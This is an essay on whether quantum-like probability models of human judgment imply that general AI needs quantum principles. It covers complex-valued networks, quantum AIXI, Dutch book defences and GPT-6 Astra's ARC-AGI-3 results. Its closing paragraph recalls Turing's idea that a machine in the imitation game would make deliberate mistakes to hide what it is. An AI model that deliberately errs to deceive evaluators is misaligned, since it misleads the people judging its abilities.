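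Nebli and colleagues proved that this design can reduce the number of dimensions a model needs. For a family of tasks in which the right answer depends on the relation between two earlier tokens, their model needs N dimensions, while a certain type of real-valued model needs a number proportional to N². The difference arises because squaring a sum produces a product for every pair of terms in it.

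The proof compares the model with a weak rival that can only rotate its memory and base its output probabilities on weighted sums of the numbers there. If the rival could also square those sums, 2N real numbers would be enough, because a complex number is a pair of real numbers and its squared size is the sum of their squares. The saving therefore comes from the squaring, which an ordinary network can also do. The proof also assumes that the tasks are varied enough, in a technical sense, and covers only a simplified model in which the rotation does not depend on the current memory. Because it counts dimensions, it cannot show that the model predicts real text better than an ordinary network with the same number of weights.

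Quantum cognition machine learning, a method from the company Qognitive, applies similar mathematics to tables of data. Training gives each column, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, its own matrix. For each row, the software looks for the state vector that best matches the values in all the columns. The matrices can be incompatible, like the projections for the Clinton and Gore questions, so a closer match on one column may mean a looser match on another. To predict a missing value, the software calculates the average that the column's matrix gives in that state.

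In 2024, Luca Candelori and colleagues used the method to estimate how many independent dimensions a dataset has, and found that noise distorted its estimates less than those of leading alternatives. This is a practical benefit for analyzing noisy data, but it does not concern human judgment. The study also compared complete methods, not a quantum-style model with a classical one of equal size.

### Quantum hardware and ideal agents

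The main argument for quantum hardware is speed. Khrennikov cites the HHL algorithm, which under certain conditions solves large systems of linear equations exponentially faster than known classical methods and might speed up the training of neural networks. One condition is that the user needs only a summary of the solution, because reading out every number would use up the time saved. Khrennikov estimates that real progress would take about 1,000 reliable quantum bits, each made from about 1,000 physical ones.

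Faster training on a quantum computer could make a machine more capable, but it would not make the machine's judgments more human, because a standard quantum computer can compute only functions that a classical computer can also compute.

*Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfectly general intelligent agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines a machine's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, weighted in the same way. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the calculation never ends.

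Perrier argues that AIXI is a classical agent in a quantum universe and that simulating quantum systems on classical machines can take exponentially more resources. In Perrier's version of AIXI, the agent and its environment can exchange quantum states as well as ordinary data.

The amount of computation a simulation needs matters for real machines but not for AIXI, which has unlimited computing power by definition. The programs that AIXI considers already include simulations of quantum systems. A quantum version would gain something if it handled quantum states directly, for example by storing a particle's state without measuring it. That could matter for a machine that runs a physics laboratory, but it has no obvious connection to how people answer surveys. The two ideal agents also can't be benchmarked against each other, since neither can run.

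The original AIXI weights programs by length, which depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly, and that the measure of intelligence based on AIXI is "entirely subjective". Quantum theory does not solve this problem, because a quantum agent that weights programs by length would also need a choice of language.

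### From human judgment to machine architecture

None of these proposals contains a full argument that general intelligence requires quantum principles. The reasoning that would lead there from the experiments on people is roughly this:

1. People's judgments break the rules of classical probability.
2. Quantum probability describes those judgments better than classical models do.
3. If a machine's hardware obeys classical probability, its answers must obey it too.
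4. So an ordinary computer cannot judge as people do.
5. A generally intelligent machine must judge as people do.
6. So a generally intelligent machine needs quantum principles.

People break the rules of classical probability if those rules require a single joint distribution for all questions, whatever their order. Quantum probability describes the effects of question order better than Bayesian models do, but several classical models that let a person's state change fit the same polls about as well.

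The step from hardware to answers is false. The earlier example, in which questions A and B are 45 degrees apart, shows why. A program can reproduce it by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1, r and s, and following these rules:

- If A comes first, say yes to A when r is below 0.958.
- If B comes first, say yes to B when r is below 0.70.
- If a question comes second, repeat the first answer when s is below 0.5, and otherwise give the opposite answer.

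Each possible run of this program is a point (r, s) in a square, and the probability of any result is the area of the region that produces it. These probabilities are classical, yet the program returns yes for B 70% of the time when B comes first and 50% when B comes second.

This does not violate classical probability, because "yes to B when B comes first" and "yes to B when B comes second" are different regions of the square. Classical probability applies to the random numbers and to everything the program does with them, but it does not require the program to answer a question the same way in two different conversations.

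Language models running on ordinary hardware already give answers that break a rule of Bayesian updating. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift on average. Suppose such a learner thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. If seeing heads would raise this to 64%, seeing tails must lower it to 54%, because 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 54 = 60. Khrennikov cites a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues, who found that language models violate this rule. Later researchers attributed the violations to how the networks encode each token's position. Khrennikov raises the possibility that they reflect a quantum-like way of combining context, but even then the models would be doing this on ordinary hardware.

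Khrennikov says that classical hardware is sufficient for quantum-like AI, so he avoids the mistake about hardware. He makes a version of it about software when he writes that classical probabilistic frameworks cannot represent order effects. This is true of Bayesian models, but the program above can represent them.

### A built-in head start

These objections don't rule out the more modest claim that quantum-style structure might help a machine learn human judgments from less data or with fewer parameters, even though the machine could learn them without it. Engineers call this kind of built-in assumption an inductive bias. For example, many image-recognition networks apply the same detectors to every part of a picture, so they don't have to learn separately what a cat looks like on the left and on the right.

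Suppose pollsters ask every pair from a set of ten yes/no questions in both orders. The results contain 190 independent numbers: ten for the answers to first questions, and two for each of the 90 ordered pairs, because the second answer can depend on the first. Three models of the results differ greatly in size:

| Model | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| A table that restates the results | 190 |
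| Private opinions, with people sometimes repeating their last answer | 56 |
| Projective, with four real dimensions and a plane for each answer | 37 |

The classical model with private opinions needs ten ratings, 45 numbers for how pairs of opinions are related, and one repeat rate. The projective model needs four numbers for each plane and three for the state vector, minus six because rotating the planes and vector together changes nothing. It has the fewest parameters of the three models, which would be an advantage if it also fitted the answers. The classical model could be made smaller by assuming that a few general attitudes, such as trust in politicians, explain most of the 45 relationships.

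Some engineering evidence suggests that related structures can help. Training a network on long sequences means passing corrections back through every step. If each step shrinks a correction by 10%, less than a billionth of it is left after 200 steps. Nebli and colleagues describe earlier networks that avoid this shrinkage by using rotations, which preserve length, and that learned memory tasks hundreds of steps long where standard networks struggled. Rotations that use only real numbers also preserve length, so avoiding the shrinkage does not require complex numbers.

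Complex numbers have helped with a type of MRI scan whose signals are naturally complex. In other work that Nebli and colleagues mention, real-valued networks matched complex-valued ones once researchers made them wider. The bias seems to help most when the data already have the matching structure, and it is an open question whether human judgments have it.

A fair test would compare four networks with the same number of weights, the same training data and the same computing budget:

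- one with complex numbers and a squared output
- one with real numbers and a squared output
- a standard network
- a standard network with a built-in memory of the last answer

Researchers would train the four networks on people's answers to some pairs of questions, test them on other pairs, and repeat the comparison with less and less training data. If the complex network needed much less data than the other three, that would justify using quantum-style structure. If the real network with a squared output did equally well, squaring would explain the advantage. If the network with a built-in memory did equally well, a simple classical assumption would be enough. The researchers should also include tasks unrelated to human judgment, to check whether the complex network is simply easier to train.

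### Would these patterns make a machine more rational?

Designers might not want a machine to have human patterns of judgment, even if it could acquire them easily. A reviewer of Khrennikov's article objected that the goal of AI is "not to describe human behavior, but rather to improve it". Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, similarly oppose treating human-like intelligence as the standard for AI.

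Khrennikov replies that the classical idea of rationality is too narrow, and that future robots should follow a "quantum rationality" in which violating the sure-thing principle can be reasonable. But a robot that copied the students' most common choices in Tversky and Shafir's betting experiment would turn down a second bet worth $50 on average, only because it had not yet heard the result of the first.

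Quantum modellers have a more precise defence, based on a standard test of rational belief. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Philosophers use such bets to argue that people's degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains.

The Linda problem shows how the test works. In the two-dimensional quantum model, "bank teller" has a probability of 0.024 and "feminist, then bank teller" has a probability of 0.093. Someone with these beliefs should be willing to sell a $100 bet on "bank teller" for $2.40 and to buy a $100 bet on "feminist bank teller" for $9.30. If a bookmaker takes the other side of both bets, the person always loses:

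| What Linda turns out to be | "Feminist bank teller" (bought) | "Bank teller" (sold) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feminist bank teller | +$90.70 | −$97.60 | −$6.90 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | −$9.30 | −$97.60 | −$106.90 |
| Not a bank teller | −$9.30 | +$2.40 | −$6.90 |

*The rational status of quantum cognition* (Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2017) argues that this Dutch book depends on the unstated assumption that "bank teller" is the same question in both bets. If "feminist" and "bank teller" are incompatible questions, "bank teller" asked alone and "bank teller" asked after "feminist" are different questions and can have different answers. The answer can then be no when "bank teller" is asked alone but yes in the combination. In that case the person wins both bets and gains $93.10, so the loss is no longer certain.

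The general proof shows that quantum probabilities for questions in one fixed order satisfy the rules that protect a gambler from a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a certain event has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers add up. The probability of a second answer given the first equals the probability of both divided by the probability of the first. A bookmaker who accepts bets on only one order therefore cannot make a Dutch book against someone who uses these probabilities.

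Pothos and colleagues give an example from outside the mind. A baby sleeps on her front 90% of the time, and her parents bet on her position at 10 and 11 o'clock. If they look only at 11, the chance of finding her on her back is 10%. But looking in at 10 wakes her, and she rolls over before going back to sleep. So the chance of finding her on her front at 10 and then on her back at 11 can be much higher than 10%, and a parent who bets accordingly is not making a mistake.

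They also tested whether context changes how people understand a question, using about 1,800 participants and three stories. In the Linda story, one group judged "bank teller" on its own, while another saw it on the same screen as "feminist" and "feminist and bank teller". Out of 100 women like Linda, the first group typically expected about 9 bank tellers and the second about 11 (averaged on a logarithmic scale and converted back). The difference was small but statistically significant, as were similar differences in the other two stories. The difference does not show that context changed what the question meant to people, because the second group had just rated "feminist", and that higher number could have pulled up their next estimate.

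The most serious objection is that Linda either works in a bank or doesn't. A bookmaker can settle both bets from the same employment record, and asking whether she is a feminist will not change it. Pothos and colleagues accept this and conclude that the usual answer to the Linda problem is still a fallacy, as is rating blond hair and blue eyes more likely than blond hair alone. In their view, people wrongly treat questions about compatible facts as incompatible.

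Pothos, Waddup and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making*, explain that the defence protects only someone who bets on a restricted set of events. Such a person might bet on the four combinations of answers to A and B, but not also on B alone as if B were the same event throughout.

They add that a classical model can avoid the Dutch book in the same way, by treating a question asked in different contexts as different questions. They prefer the quantum model because it limits how those versions of a question can differ. That limit may be a good reason for a psychologist to prefer the quantum model, but it doesn't come from the Dutch book argument. Any classical state-changing model, such as baby Eve, gives coherent odds for each order of questions.

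Results about bets on real quantum systems support the same conclusion. Steeger (2017), in *Betting on Quantum Objects*, proved roughly that if state vectors give a person's ideal beliefs, only quantum probabilities avoid a Dutch book. *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent who believes that a system is quantum. In both cases, the rational probabilities depend on what the bet is about. A physicist and an AI on an ordinary computer should both use quantum probabilities for an electron, but neither has a reason to use them for Linda's job.

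A capable machine should account for the order of its questions or observations when they change what it is studying, as when it interviews a person or checks on a sleeping baby. It should also be able to predict that people will commit the conjunction fallacy, which would be useful to a pollster or a teacher. Neither ability requires the machine to commit the fallacy in its own estimates.

### What tests of general intelligence measure

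Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) concern what a system can do and do not require it to make human errors. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *A Definition of AGI* requires a system to match a well-educated adult in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. A fallacy that reduces a machine's reward lowers its score under the definition in *Universal Intelligence*.

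OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. A week later, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with tests that researchers had proposed. It noted that neither man had defined AGI and that no test is generally accepted.

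Some of the strongest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its goal and rules, and plan a solution. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with software that preserved its internal reasoning between moves. With that software, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its scores were lower on a test of computer use (72.6%) and on AutomationBench (41.4%).

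ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. In *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out many aspects of general intelligence and that there may never be a single test for it.

Astra weakens one argument for quantum-like AI, though it does not settle whether a classical machine can be generally intelligent. In January 2026, Khrennikov listed poor adaptability in dynamic environments among the weaknesses of current AI and suggested that quantum-style architectures could address it. Eight months later, Astra, a neural network running on ordinary chips, was learning new games with fewer actions than most people need.

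These scores do not measure whether Astra shows order effects or commits the conjunction fallacy, and a system can score highly without doing either. GPT-5 was an earlier example, since its probability judgments were far more coherent than people's.

One of the tests in AGI Society's comparison, Alan Turing's imitation game, could reward human errors. In the game, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A judge who knows the psychology literature could invent a new version of the Linda problem and suspect whichever player doesn't make the usual human error. Turing anticipated this kind of trap in 1950, when he suggested that a machine asked to do arithmetic would make deliberate mistakes to avoid giving itself away. An ordinary computer can also make deliberate mistakes about probabilities.
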